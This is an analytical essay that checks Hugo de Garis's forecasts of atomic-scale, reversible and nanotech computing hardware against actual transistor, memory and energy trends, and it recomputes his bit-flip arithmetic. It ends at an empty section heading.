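# Hugo de Garis's computing hardware forecasts checked against actual compute trends

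## What de Garis predicted and how he calculated it

Hugo de Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, is a computer scientist who spent most of his career trying to build artificial brains. He trained in applied mathematics and theoretical physics and worked in Japan for eight years. According to *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), he received his doctorate in Brussels in 1991, later directed the Artificial Brain Lab at Xiamen University in China, and retired in 2010. His best-known hardware, the CAM-Brain Machine, evolved small neural networks by wiring up circuits at random, scoring them, copying the best with small changes, and repeating the process.

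He also coined the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", for a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. He usually puts the difference at trillions of trillions of times, a figure he got from a calculation about computer hardware. His book draft *The Artilect War* (2001) gives the calculation its own chapter, partly because a literary agent had called an earlier version "fantastical". He published a short version in February 2001 as an essay, *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, and a blunter one in a 2008 conference paper also titled *The Artilect War*.

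### Bits, transistors and Moore's law

Computers represent every number and symbol as a string of binary digits, or bits, each of which is a 0 or a 1. Chips are thin slices of silicon with circuits on the surface, and the transistors in those circuits are tiny electronic switches that store and change the bits. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at a regular interval, which most people now put at about two years. This observation about the industry is called Moore's law, and no physical principle guarantees it.

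De Garis introduces Moore as a co-founder of Intel, but Moore co-founded it later. In 1965 he worked at Fairchild Semiconductor, as the researcher Neil Thompson points out in an interview with MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory. Thompson adds that people disagree about what they mean by Moore's law, and de Garis himself gives different doubling times. In the book draft he writes "every year or two" in one chapter and roughly 18 months in the glossary, and in the essay he uses about a year. Over the 19 years from 2001 to 2020, the number of transistors on a chip would grow by a factor of about 520,000 if it doubled every year, about 6,500 if it doubled every 18 months, and about 720 if it doubled every two years.

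De Garis also treats speed as part of Moore's law. In the essay, he says components shrink by half each year, which halves the distance between them and so doubles the speed of signals. But halving the distance between components on a flat chip makes room for four times as many, while Moore's law predicts only twice as many. Doubling the number requires reducing the distance by only about 30 per cent. A separate rule, Dennard scaling, links transistor size to speed.

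### The five premises

Stripped of the politics that surrounds it in his writing, the hardware argument goes like this.

1. Chips keep shrinking until one atom holds one bit, in about 2020. The book draft suggests a way to do it: an atom with an electron at a higher energy level than usual counts as a 1, and an unexcited atom counts as a 0. A handheld object would then have about 10^24 components, a trillion trillion. De Garis calls it an Avogadro Machine, after the chemist whose number (about 6 × 10^23) relates lumps of matter on a human scale to the molecules in them.
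2. Each atom can switch between 0 and 1 in a femtosecond, which is 10^-15 seconds.
3. Computers can work reversibly, so that one can always get back from the outputs to the inputs, and reversible circuits give off no heat. Without heat, engineers can fill a solid block with circuitry, where today they use the surface of a slice, and they can make the block any size. De Garis goes as far as asteroids.
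4. Molecular nanotechnology, the placing of atoms in exact positions by molecule-sized machines, makes it possible to build such things. For the larger machines he preferred a method closer to the growth of an embryo, in which the parts assemble themselves.
5. Atom-sized components obey quantum mechanics, so an artilect will be a quantum computer. In his account a register of N quantum bits handles 2^N cases in the time an ordinary register needs for one.

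The first two premises produce the handheld figure, but the handheld machine depends on the third, reversible computing, as much as the asteroid-sized one does. De Garis writes that circuits at molecular density would get so hot under ordinary, irreversible computing that they would explode.

De Garis never uses the fifth premise to calculate a rate. In the book draft, he takes N as 10^40 for an asteroid, asks what 2^N would be, and concludes that his figure of trillions of trillions of trillions is "astronomically TOO SMALL". All the rates below count ordinary bits, so progress in quantum computing does not affect them.

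### The sums

De Garis measures computing power in bit flips per second, where a flip is one change of a stored bit from 0 to 1 or back. For the brain, he starts with 10^11 neurons, each connected to about 10^4 others, which makes 10^15 synapses. He assumes each synapse signals at a maximum of 10 bits a second, which gives a total of 10^16 bits a second. For the machines, he uses only two figures, the number of atoms and the rate at which each one flips.

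| Object | His inputs | Product of the inputs | Figure he gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10^11 neurons × 10^4 synapses × 10 bits a second | 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Handheld machine (2008 paper) | 10^24 atoms × 10^15 flips a second | 10^39 | 10^40 |
| Asteroid (2001 essay) | 10^36 atoms × 10^15 flips a second | 10^51 | 10^55 |
| Asteroid (2008 paper) | no atom count; 10^15 flips a second | none | 10^52 |

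The handheld figure is ten times what de Garis's inputs give, but it is closer to the result for a real apple. A 150-gram apple, treated as water, contains about 1.5 × 10^25 atoms, which at 10^15 flips each gives 1.5 × 10^40. De Garis does not make this calculation, and his own 10^24 atoms would amount to about 20 grams of carbon.

De Garis's figures for the asteroid are less consistent. The essay describes a body "hundreds of kilometers across" with a trillion trillion trillion (10^36) atoms. His rate of 10^55 flips a second requires 10^40 atoms, which is the number in the book draft from the same year, so the essay's atom count is probably a slip. Neither count fits the size he describes. A ball of ordinary rock one kilometre across has a mass of a little over a trillion kilograms and contains roughly 4 × 10^37 atoms. A rock with 10^36 atoms would therefore be about 300 metres wide, and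 one with 10^40 would be six or seven kilometres wide. A body 200 kilometres across would have about 3 × 10^44 atoms. By 2008 he describes the asteroid as only "kilometers across" and gives a rate of 10^52 flips a second, which is about right for a body one kilometre wide.

The slips hardly affect his conclusion. The 2008 paper puts the handheld machine at 10^24 times the brain, and the corrected product is 10^23. Even if the brain does a million times more than de Garis allowed, the ratio would still be 10^17. The errors don't change his date either, because he takes 2020 from his first premise, the shrinking of components, before he multiplies anything.

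A bigger problem is that the multiplication treats every atom in the object as a working bit that flips every femtosecond. That leaves no atoms for wiring, power or controlling which bits flip, so 10^39 is an upper limit for a machine of that size and gives little indication of what a working one would achieve. His brain figure is an upper limit too, since it assumes every synapse signals at its maximum rate. A flip is also not the same as a useful step in a computation. De Garis partly concedes this in the essay, where he grants that speed and size "do not automatically equate to massive intelligence" and calls them prerequisites.

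The book draft's second comparison is based on storage and gives a different answer. De Garis allows a trillion bits to simulate one neuron, which he thinks may be overkill, and assumes the brain has 10^10 neurons, a tenth of the number he uses elsewhere. A brain then needs 10^22 bits, so an asteroid that stores 10^40 bits has room for 10^18 brains. He also argues from speed. Signals between neurons travel at hundreds of metres a second at most, while electronic signals travel at close to the speed of light, about a million times faster. An artilect with only human intelligence would finish a four-year doctorate in about 30 seconds.

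In the same draft, de Garis also claims that a grain of sugar has more potential computing capacity than the human brain "by a factor of trillions". A grain of half a milligram contains about 4 × 10^19 atoms. In bit flips, it exceeds his figure for the brain by a factor of 4 × 10^18, far more than he claimed. In storage, it falls short of the 10^22 bits he allots to a brain by a factor of about 250. For small objects, his argument therefore depends almost entirely on femtosecond switching, and atomic storage alone would not be enough for an artilect in a sugar grain.

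### How firmly he put it

How harshly to score the forecast depends on which version one takes, because de Garis hedged it differently from one text to the next.

De Garis's forecast is usually conditional in the 2001 book draft. One bit per atom becomes possible "if Moore's Law continues unstopped until 2020 or thereabouts", and he repeats this condition in the introduction, the account of his own plans and the glossary. Molecular-scale electronics, with its huge capacities, arrives "perhaps by the 2020s". But when he describes the work ahead of him, he sometimes drops the condition and writes that he and other brain builders will have the technologies they need within "a mere 20 years".

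In the 2001 essay, de Garis replaces the condition with two probabilities. He calls it "likely" that the trend will last until 2020, by which time circuitry will have reached the atomic scale. He uses a stronger phrase, "very probably", for reaching one bit on one atom "within a single human generation". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that deadline falls between 2026 and 2031, so a generous reader could say it has only just arrived.

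By 2008, de Garis had dropped most of his hedges. The heading in the conference paper is "1 bit/atom by 2020", and the text under it extrapolates Moore's law to that point with no "if", no starting density and no count of doublings. In the book draft, he wrote that quantum computers could "often" perform 2^N operations, and in 2008 he left out the "often". Some of this is compression, since the paper gives most of its technologies a single paragraph. The date is also still a little loose, because just above that heading he reports the view that Moore's law will hold for "another 15 years or so", until transistors reach atomic size, which points to about 2023. But the 2008 version is the fairest one to hold him to, because he chose to state it flatly when he had seven more years of evidence than in 2001 and was closer to the deadline.

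Making the forecast conditional on Moore's law protects it only if Moore's law fails. If transistor counts kept doubling until 2020 and nobody could build a machine with one bit on each atom, the conditional forecast is also wrong, at least for anyone who uses "Moore's law" to mean transistor counts. Someone who also uses it to mean speed, as de Garis often did, could reply that the condition had failed.

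His recent statements leave the date out. The abstract for his 2025 talk at Future Day, an annual event for futurists, has none. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* (2026), posted on 10 June, is a written summary of a 90-minute interview with him. According to the summary, de Garis still expects minds that exceed the human one by a factor of trillions of trillions, on hardware that may go past nanotechnology to "femtotech and beyond". It gives no year for any of that hardware. The summary is weak evidence for his exact words, but it suggests that he has not scaled back his claim since 2020 passed.

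In the 2001 draft, de Garis called femtotech, meaning engineering at the scale of particles inside the atomic nucleus, "only a speculation" and probably impossible for human beings, though perhaps not for artilects. He expected it to outperform nanotechnology by a factor of a trillion trillion in the same volume and time. He doesn't show how he got this figure, but it is easy to reconstruct. Components a million times smaller in each direction fit 10^18 times more densely, and if they also run a million times faster, the total gain is 10^24.

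### What he dated to 2020 and what he left to the century

Only three of de Garis's hardware predictions had deadlines that have now passed. The clearest is one bit per atom. A related prediction is the Avogadro Machine, which de Garis, writing in 2001, expected to be able to build in 20 years. He attributed the third to others, writing that "many scientists" felt nanotechnology would probably be well established by about 2020.

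De Garis gave no year for reversible computing or quantum computing. In the book draft he called both "only a question of time", and in 2008 he said that topological quantum computers, which are designed to resist noise, would "soon" make quantum computing practical. He predicted that the asteroid-sized machine would come "sooner or later".

De Garis said only that artilects would arrive this century. In 2001 he expected to live another 30 or 40 years, but not long enough to see a true one. He said the first machines with some interesting degree of intelligence, which would start what he called the "climbing time", would not appear before 2030. He got that date by adding about ten years to when he expected true nanotechnology, so it moves later if nanotechnology is late.

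## From shrinking transistors to one bit per atom

De Garis expected chips to keep getting faster because their signals would have less far to travel. Light covers 300 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors' *Front End Processes* (2001), part of the chip industry's shared forecast, gives about that distance between neighbouring wires on a 2001 processor. If the travel time of light had determined their speed, those chips would have run at roughly de Garis's 10^15 switches a second. The fastest ran at 2 billion cycles a second, 500,000 times slower.

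### Why smaller transistors were faster

Most of the delay comes from moving electric charge. A transistor passes on a signal by filling or draining the charge on a wire and on the next transistor, and smaller parts hold less charge. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues worked out what happens if engineers shrink everything together. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) sets out the rule. Divide every length and every voltage by the same factor κ, typically 1.4 for each new generation of chips, and the following happens:

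- Each transistor takes up 1/κ² of its old area, so about twice as many fit on the chip.
- The delay falls to 1/κ, so the chip can run 1.4 times faster.
- The energy of one switch depends on capacitance (the charge held per volt) times voltage squared. Capacitance falls to 1/κ and voltage squared to 1/κ², so the energy falls to 1/κ³, or about 36 per cent.
- Power per unit of area is the number of transistors times their speed times the energy per switch, which is κ² × κ × 1/κ³ = 1.

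Chips could therefore get denser and faster without producing more heat per square millimetre, as long as the voltage kept falling.

Manufacturers never followed the rule exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues from Stanford, Intel and IBM, shows that clock frequency roughly doubled with each generation, well above the rule's factor of 1.4. Designers got the extra speed by cutting the work into shorter steps, so a signal passed through fewer transistors in each clock cycle. Power density rose about thirtyfold. Part of the trend that de Garis extrapolated therefore came from shortening the steps, which was separate from shrinking the transistors and which designers could not repeat forever.

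### Why the speed-up ended

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate, the electrode that controls it, passes a threshold. If engineers lower the supply voltage, they have to lower the threshold too, or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor below its threshold still leaks a little current, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. How steeply it grows depends on the electrons' heat energy, and so on temperature, which doesn't fall as transistors shrink. According to *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006), lowering the threshold by about 100 millivolts in a hot chip increases leakage tenfold. Supply voltages were already near 1 volt, so engineers could not lower them much further.

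This was more a trade-off than a hard limit. Horowitz and colleagues say that designers deliberately let leakage rise to around 30 per cent of the power that does useful work, because that gave the lowest total power. Lowering the threshold further would have raised total power. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks at the full rate, power density doubles with every generation. Dennard and colleagues project a fourfold rise over two generations.

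The other leak was through the gate insulator, the thin layer that separates the gate from the silicon beneath. The 2001 roadmap warned that electrons would tunnel through silicon dioxide thinner than about 1.5 nanometres. Its leakage limit for fast chips rose a hundredfold between 2001 and 2007, and it reported that nobody had yet found a suitable replacement material. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) says the problem arose when the insulator was fewer than seven atoms thick, and dates both the switch to hafnium-based insulators and the end of rising clock speeds to 2007. So chips did reach the atomic scale well before 2020, but only in the thickness of one layer, and the industry responded by switching to a material that allowed a thicker layer.

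Clock speeds have barely moved since. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 2 billion cycles a second in 2001 and 3.8 billion in 2004. The fastest desktop processors now manage about 6 billion in short bursts. Had the 2001 figure doubled every year, it would have reached 10^15 in 2020, which matches the femtosecond switch, although de Garis doesn't show any such calculation. The real figure is about 170,000 times lower. This comparison somewhat understates transistor speed, since a signal passes through a chain of transistors in each cycle. With 20 in the chain, the number Dennard and colleagues use in their model, each takes about 8 picoseconds, which is still 8,000 times too slow.

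Physics allows a bit to flip in a femtosecond. Changing a system's state that fast requires roughly one electronvolt of energy, and electrons in atoms have energies of that order. In 2025 Mohammed Hassan's group at the University of Arizona used laser pulses shorter than a femtosecond to switch a current in a graphene transistor. This supports the premise about speed, but the laser is far larger than the transistor, so the experiment doesn't show that a machine could hold 10^24 such switches. De Garis's suggested way of storing a bit is also a problem, because an atom in an ordinary excited state typically drops back within tens of nanoseconds. A "1" would be lost unless the machine kept restoring it or used one of the rarer long-lived states.

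### What a "2 nanometre" chip measures

Density kept improving after speed stopped, but the names of chip generations exaggerate the improvement. The number in the name used to be half the distance between the closest wires, which roughly equalled the length of a transistor's gate. EDACafe (2020) describes how marketing pressure in the 1990s led companies to average the two measurements, then to use only the gate, until the name became only a label. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* dates the complete break between name and measurement to the 22 and 28 nanometre generations. It adds that Intel's "10 nm" chips are about as dense as the "7 nm" chips of its main rivals, TSMC and Samsung. An IEEE Spectrum article, *The Node Is Nonsense*, reports that Paolo Gargini, chairman of the industry roadmap, wanted a three-number label whose first two numbers would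 be the spacing of gates and of wires.

The spacings in the current "2 nm" class of chips are far larger than 2 nanometres. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives figures from imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the large chipmakers. Gates are about 48 nanometres apart, and a basic logic cell is about 132 nanometres tall. The closest wires are 22 nanometres apart, according to Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*. In 2001 de Garis expected quantum effects to severely disturb currents in wires narrower than 100 nanometres, pushing the industry towards electronics that used those effects. Wires at this 22-nanometre spacing are about 11 nanometres wide. They have higher resistance than thick copper, but they still work as wires.

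The chip generation planned for 2038 would still fall far short of de Garis's one bit per atom. It is labelled "0.3 nanometres", which is less than the distance between neighbouring atoms on a silicon surface, but its transistor gates would be 39 nanometres apart, in cells about 50 nanometres tall. A simple logic gate puts four transistors in a cell three gate-spacings wide, so each transistor would take up about 1,500 square nanometres, or the area of about 10,000 surface atoms.

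The table compares chips from around the time of the forecast, its due date and now. DRAM is a computer's main memory and stores each bit as charge on a capacitor. SRAM is the faster memory inside processors and usually uses six transistors per bit.

| Measure | About 2001 | About 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 0.19 million (Pentium 4) | 134 million (Apple M1) | about 210 million (imec's "2 nm" logic cell) |
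| SRAM cell, square micrometres | 2 to 3 | 0.021 (TSMC "5 nm") | about 0.02 |
| DRAM chip area per bit, square micrometres | 0.24 | 0.003 (Micron, early 2021) | about 0.0017 |
| Silicon surface atoms per DRAM bit | 1.6 million | 20,000 | about 11,500 |

The 2026 transistor figure covers only logic cells, while the earlier two cover whole chips, so the comparison may overstate recent progress. The last DRAM column is calculated using the density gains Micron announced for its two latest generations.

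Transistor density rose by a factor of about 700 between Intel's Pentium 4, released in November 2000, and Apple's M1, released in November 2020, doubling every 2.1 years. Moore's law in its usual two-year form therefore more or less held until 2020. The condition de Garis attached to his forecast was roughly met for transistors, but the result he predicted still didn't follow. Memory improved more slowly, with DRAM density doubling about every three years. According to SemiWiki, SRAM cells have virtually stopped shrinking in the most advanced processes.

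### Counting the atoms under one bit

A silicon surface has about 6.8 atoms per square nanometre. In 2001 a DRAM cell, without the circuits around it, covered about 0.13 square micrometres, or 130,000 square nanometres. That area has about 880,000 surface atoms. Since 2^20 is a little over a million, shrinking the cell to one atom takes just under 20 doublings of density.

Doubling every year leads to one bit per atom in 2020 or 2021, doubling every 18 months around 2030, and doubling every two years around 2040. De Garis's date therefore follows from the fastest of the rates he quoted. Taken literally, his statement that components halve in size means that four times as many fit each year, which would have taken only ten years and set the deadline at 2011.

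The industry expected much slower progress. The 2001 roadmap assumed a new generation every three years, and its last entry, for 2016, gave DRAM wires a half-spacing of 22 nanometres. A memory cell at that scale would cover about 13,000 surface atoms, so de Garis would have needed almost 14 more doublings in the next four years to reach one bit per atom. The industry's engineers were close on density, though they made other mistakes, such as expecting clock speeds of nearly 29 billion cycles a second by 2016.

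Counting only surface atoms is also generous to de Garis, because his handheld machine uses atoms throughout its volume. Flash memory, used in phones and solid-state drives, shows how much this matters. Flash cells became unreliable below about 28 nanometres, according to a presentation hosted by Princeton ACM, and manufacturers began stacking them in layers. In 2024 Samsung presented a 280-layer chip that held 28.5 billion bits per square millimetre. Each bit takes up 35 square nanometres of the chip's surface, or about 240 surface atoms, so flash looks only eight doublings from the target.

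But the stack is about 11,000 nanometres thick if each layer is 40 nanometres thick, so each bit takes up about 390,000 cubic nanometres. Solid silicon has 50 atoms per cubic nanometre, and the other materials in the stack are not very different, so one bit uses about 20 million atoms. Reaching one atom per bit would take 24 doublings in density, or until the 2070s if density doubles every two years.

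Adding layers doesn't bring that date closer. A presentation at the storage conference FMS (2024) gives 2030 as the target for 1,000 layers, and Counterpoint Research's *Scaling to 1000 Layer 3D NAND in the AI Era* (2024) forecasts that such chips will hold 100 billion bits per square millimetre. If the layers stay 40 nanometres thick, each bit will still use 20 million atoms. Stacking makes storage cheaper and more compact on a circuit board, but only smaller cells or more bits in each cell reduce the number of atoms per bit.

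### One bit on one atom in the laboratory

De Garis wrote that it would be "possible" to store a bit on an atom, and physicists have done that. All the memories below depend on a scanning tunnelling microscope, which moves a sharp metal tip over a surface and can sense or shift single atoms.

In *Bistability in Atomic-Scale Antiferromagnets* (2012), Loth, Baumann and colleagues at IBM reported storing a bit in 12 iron atoms. The magnetic moments of neighbouring atoms pointed in opposite directions, and the two possible arrangements stood for 0 and 1. The team built eight such bits from 96 atoms and could switch one in nanoseconds. The bits lasted for hours, but only within a few degrees of absolute zero.

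*A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory* (Kalff, Rebergen and colleagues, 2016) describes the largest of these memories, built at Delft University of Technology. The researchers covered copper with a layer of chlorine atoms that had gaps in it, and moved the gaps by sliding atoms into them. The position of each gap stood for 0 or 1. The memory held about 8,000 bits and remained stable up to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Its density was 502 trillion bits per square inch, or roughly ten chlorine sites per bit. Writing a block of 64 bits took minutes.

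Natterer, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Reading and writing single-atom magnets*, literally met the forecast of one bit per atom, three years early. Working at IBM, they used pulses of current to magnetise single holmium atoms on a magnesium oxide film, and read them back hours later. They stored two bits in two atoms, at around 1 kelvin. Natterer later found that the atoms keep their state for many minutes at 35 kelvin.

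The most encouraging result for a future product came from the University of Alberta. Achal and colleagues (2018), in *Lithography for robust and editable atomic-scale silicon devices and memories*, removed and replaced single hydrogen atoms on silicon. They stored 192 bits at 1.1 quadrillion bits per square inch, or about four silicon surface atoms per bit. The pattern is stable at room temperature, but they wrote it in a vacuum with a very cold microscope. Chemists have since raised the temperature for magnetic storage. In 2025 a team from Manchester and the Australian National University made a molecule containing one dysprosium atom that keeps some magnetic memory up to 100 kelvin, but they measured a bulk sample and did not write to individual molecules.

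The tip is a bigger obstacle to a product than the need for cold and vacuum. It handles one site at a time and reaches only the surface, so the rest of the crystal stores nothing. At Alberta's density, the 10^24 bits of an Avogadro Machine would cover about 0.6 square kilometres of flawless silicon. A single tip writing a billion bits a second, far faster than any of these teams managed, would need 30 million years to write them all.

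How far these experiments support de Garis's forecast depends on what he meant by "possible", and his own text suggests he meant more than a laboratory demonstration. In the book draft, he ties the claim to the size of components in "mass memory chips", and he expected to build brains out of the result. The experiment with two holmium atoms in a cryostat shows that the physics works, which few physicists doubted.

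### Molecular nanotechnology

De Garis intended to build his machines with molecular nanotechnology, which the engineer Eric Drexler had made famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler's central device was the assembler, a molecule-sized machine with an arm that presses reactive molecules against a workpiece so that bonds form exactly where the designer wants them. A single assembler would be too slow to make anything large. At a million atoms a second, it would need about 30 billion years to put together 10^24 atoms. Drexler therefore proposed that assemblers build copies of themselves. Sixty doublings would turn one into more than 10^18, enough to finish the same job in about a second.

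Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that this could not work. A chemical reaction involves all the atoms around the place where the bond forms, so an assembler would have to control many atoms at once. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit. They would be too sticky as well, because an atom that bonds to a finger well enough to be carried may not come off.

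Drexler replied that assemblers don't need such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build a cell's proteins, position whole molecules, which then react by ordinary chemistry. In their 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley accepted the comparison but objected that enzymes work in water, and life in water doesn't make steel or silicon crystals. He asked what chemistry assemblers would use if they worked without water. Drexler answered that a machine could guide reactive molecules together without a solvent and keep them away from anything they should not touch. Smalley thought that pushing molecules together would not control how they reacted.

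The dispute is over whether mechanical positioning can drive a wide enough range of reactions, reliably enough, to build complicated solids. Experiments have weakened the most general form of the sticky-fingers objection. Sugimoto, Pou and colleagues (2008) used the tip of an atomic force microscope to swap single tin and silicon atoms at room temperature, and wrote the letters "Si" with them, which showed that a tip can pick up an atom and release it. But they were exchanging similar atoms on one well-chosen surface, which is far from building a three-dimensional machine. Smalley did not prove an assembler impossible, but nobody has built one in the forty years that Drexler and others have argued for it.

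In 2026, separate technologies each do part of what an assembler was supposed to do. Scanning probes place single atoms precisely, but slowly and on surfaces. *Digital atomic scale fabrication an inverse Moore's Law*, by researchers from two universities and Zyvex Labs, a Texas company founded to pursue atomically precise manufacturing, argues for investing in this technology now but expects it to start slowly in a few niche markets. DNA folds itself into designed shapes by the billion, and in 2018 a group in Munich built a DNA arm 25 nanometres long that they could swing with an electric field. DNA construction works in water and makes things out of DNA, much as Smalley would have predicted. Chip factories build complicated solid devices in huge numbers and can deposit some materials one atomic layer at a time, but they do not control where each atom goes.

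The statistician Cosma Shalizi was an early enthusiast for Drexler's vision. In July 2026 he added to his notebook page *Nanotechnology* (1995) that molecular technology keeps improving but has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines". He writes that even people whom Drexler inspired ended up with something wetter and messier, closer to chemistry than to clockwork. This counts less against de Garis than it might seem, because he preferred growth to assembly lines and doubted whether the infrastructure for molecular factories would be practical, though nobody can grow a computer either.

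In *Femtotech*, de Garis (2011) calls nanotechnology "well established, and well funded", nine years before his deadline. That is true of research into very small structures, but not of the atom-by-atom construction he described in 2001, which his hardware argument requires. In the same article, he proposes computing at a scale 100,000 times smaller than the atom, using quarks (the particles inside protons and neutrons) and the gluons that bind them. He presents this as possible in principle, but nobody has built any part of it.

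## Heat, reversible computing and quantum computing

An Avogadro Machine could explode from its own heat when switched on. De Garis recognized this problem, and his solution was reversible computing, which he ranked among the greatest scientific discoveries of the twentieth century.

### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. In the book draft, de Garis uses it to explain how computers lose information, since an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. He counts the loss as one bit because two bits go in and one comes out. For random inputs, the loss is about 1.2 bits, because an output that is 0 three times out of four carries less than one bit of information.

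At the level of atoms, the laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of a closed system never turn into the same state. If a gate merges several states into one, the difference between them has to end up in the gate's surroundings as heat, the random motion of atoms. Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out the minimum amount of heat in 1961. Frank's *Physical Limits of Computing* gives it as 9.57 × 10^-24 joules per bit for each kelvin of temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules, the Landauer limit.

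If each of the handheld machine's 10^40 flips a second erased a bit, the machine would release about 3 × 10^19 watts, over a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. At the corrected figure of 10^39 flips a second, it would still release 17 times that sunlight. A carbon atom that erased a bit every femtosecond would take less than a trillionth of a second to collect enough heat to break free of its neighbours. De Garis was therefore right that ordinary logic would make the machine explode.

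### Computing without erasing

The Fredkin gate has three inputs and three outputs. It swaps the second and third bits if the first is 1 and leaves them unchanged if the first is 0. Applying the gate twice restores the original inputs, so it loses no information. It can also act as an AND gate. If the third input is held at 0, the third output is 1 only when the first two inputs are both 1. The other two outputs carry the extra bits needed to recover the inputs.

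Leftovers pile up in a long calculation, and wiping them would release the heat that the gates had avoided. Charles Bennett, also of IBM, published the solution in 1973:

1. Run the calculation forwards through reversible gates and keep all the leftovers.
2. Copy the answer into blank memory.
3. Run the calculation backwards, which turns the leftovers back into the original inputs and blank memory.

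De Garis describes this method correctly and says it may take twice as long as ordinary computing, but he leaves out the memory it needs. If each atom in the handheld machine produced one leftover bit per flip, the leftover bits would fill the machine in a femtosecond. The machine would have to run backwards almost constantly, or use one of Bennett's later schemes, which need less memory but more time. The circuit-design tool *RENESIS* (2026) converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones and compares the energy saved with the extra lines, leftover bits and backward steps required.

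### How close to "heatless" a machine could get

Avoiding erasure removes only the Landauer part of the heat. Real circuits lose far more when they move charge. An ordinary gate connects a wire abruptly to the power supply and loses ½CV² as heat, where C is the wire's capacitance and V the voltage. In adiabatic switching, the voltage rises gradually over a time t, and the loss falls to roughly CV² × RC/t, where R is the resistance. This needs reversible logic, because a circuit can return the charge to the supply only if it can undo the step that put it there. Halving the speed halves the loss per switch, a trade that *RENESIS* describes as "roughly one for one", so the loss never reaches zero at any finite speed.

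De Garis wanted a machine that combined femtosecond switching with negligible heat. The quantum speed limit sets the minimum energy for a bit flip at Planck's constant divided by 4t, where t is the switching time, so a one-femtosecond flip requires at least about one electronvolt, or 1.7 × 10^-19 joules. At 10^39 flips a second, the handheld machine's flips would involve a total of 1.7 × 10^20 joules every second. To stay near 100 watts, it could lose only 6 × 10^-19 of that energy as heat.

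Errors make the target even harder to reach, because a machine that corrects an error must eventually erase its record of what went wrong. If the machine used all 100 watts to erase bits at the Landauer limit, each atom could erase one bit about every 30 seconds, or one per roughly 3 × 10^16 flips, so errors would have to be rarer than that.

A slower machine is more plausible. If a femtosecond flip loses all its energy and the loss falls in proportion to speed, a 100-watt machine could flip each atom about 800,000 times a second. The table compares this machine with de Garis's version and with ordinary logic, counting each ordinary logic operation as one erased bit. The last row uses the estimate in Fanatical Futurist's *reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce ai energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025) that current chips use over a thousand times the minimum energy to erase a bit.

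| A handheld machine on 100 watts | Bit flips a second | Multiple of de Garis's brain figure |
|---|---|---|
| Femtosecond flips, almost no heat (de Garis) | 10^39 | 10^23 |
| Reversible, slowed down to limit heat | about 8 × 10^29 | about 80 trillion |
| Ordinary logic at the Landauer limit | about 3.5 × 10^22 | about 3.5 million |
| Ordinary logic at 1,000 times the limit | about 3.5 × 10^19 | about 3,500 |

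Dropping the "heatless" claim therefore lowers de Garis's figure for the reversible machine by a factor of about a billion, which still leaves it far above his figure for the brain. But the machine needs 10^24 working parts, which nobody can build. Real transistors also leak current while idle, so slowing them down eventually stops saving energy.

His claim that reversible machines have "no limit to size" fails for a related reason. A machine produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. A ball one kilometre across at room temperature radiates about 1.4 billion watts. At de Garis's rate of 10^52 flips a second, each flip could release only about 10^-43 joules of heat, roughly a million times less than in the handheld machine.

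Cooling the computer doesn't avoid the limit either. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the physical minimum energy to flip at -269°C. The Landauer limit is about 70 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would use about 70 joules to pump each joule of heat up to room temperature, which cancels the gain.

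### The reversible chips that exist

In the 1990s Michael Frank and other students at MIT built chips that showed reversible logic could work. Their circuits recovered energy, but the external power supply wasted it. Frank later joined Vaire Computing, a London company that has put the power supply on the chip. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Vaire's Ice River chip, tested in August 2025, used around 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

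Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that the chip runs at 500 million cycles a second. A conventional driver would have used 1.41 times as much energy on the chip's adder, which matches the 30 per cent saving, and 1.77 times as much on a simple bank of capacitors. Simulations had predicted a factor of two. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe, in *vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*, that the company deliberately kept the logic simple and put most of its effort into the resonator, the part that sends energy back and forth.

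Ice River is an advance because it saves energy even after counting the losses in its own power supply. But it is two million times slower than a femtosecond switch and still loses most of the energy an ordinary chip would. A superconducting design in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) does much better, recycling 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. De Garis's machine could lose no more than about one part in a billion billion.

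Vaire plans to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, according to FirstPrinciples, which also cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times more efficient than ordinary ones. Aatmesh Shrivastava, an engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that the technology would take a long time to become mainstream, partly because adiabatic computing is slow. Packing more chips closely together could make up for the slowness, but at a higher cost. In 2001 de Garis thought pressure from Moore's law made the switch to reversible computing inevitable, but twenty-five years later the industry still trains AI on ordinary, irreversible chips.

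### Three-dimensional chips came first

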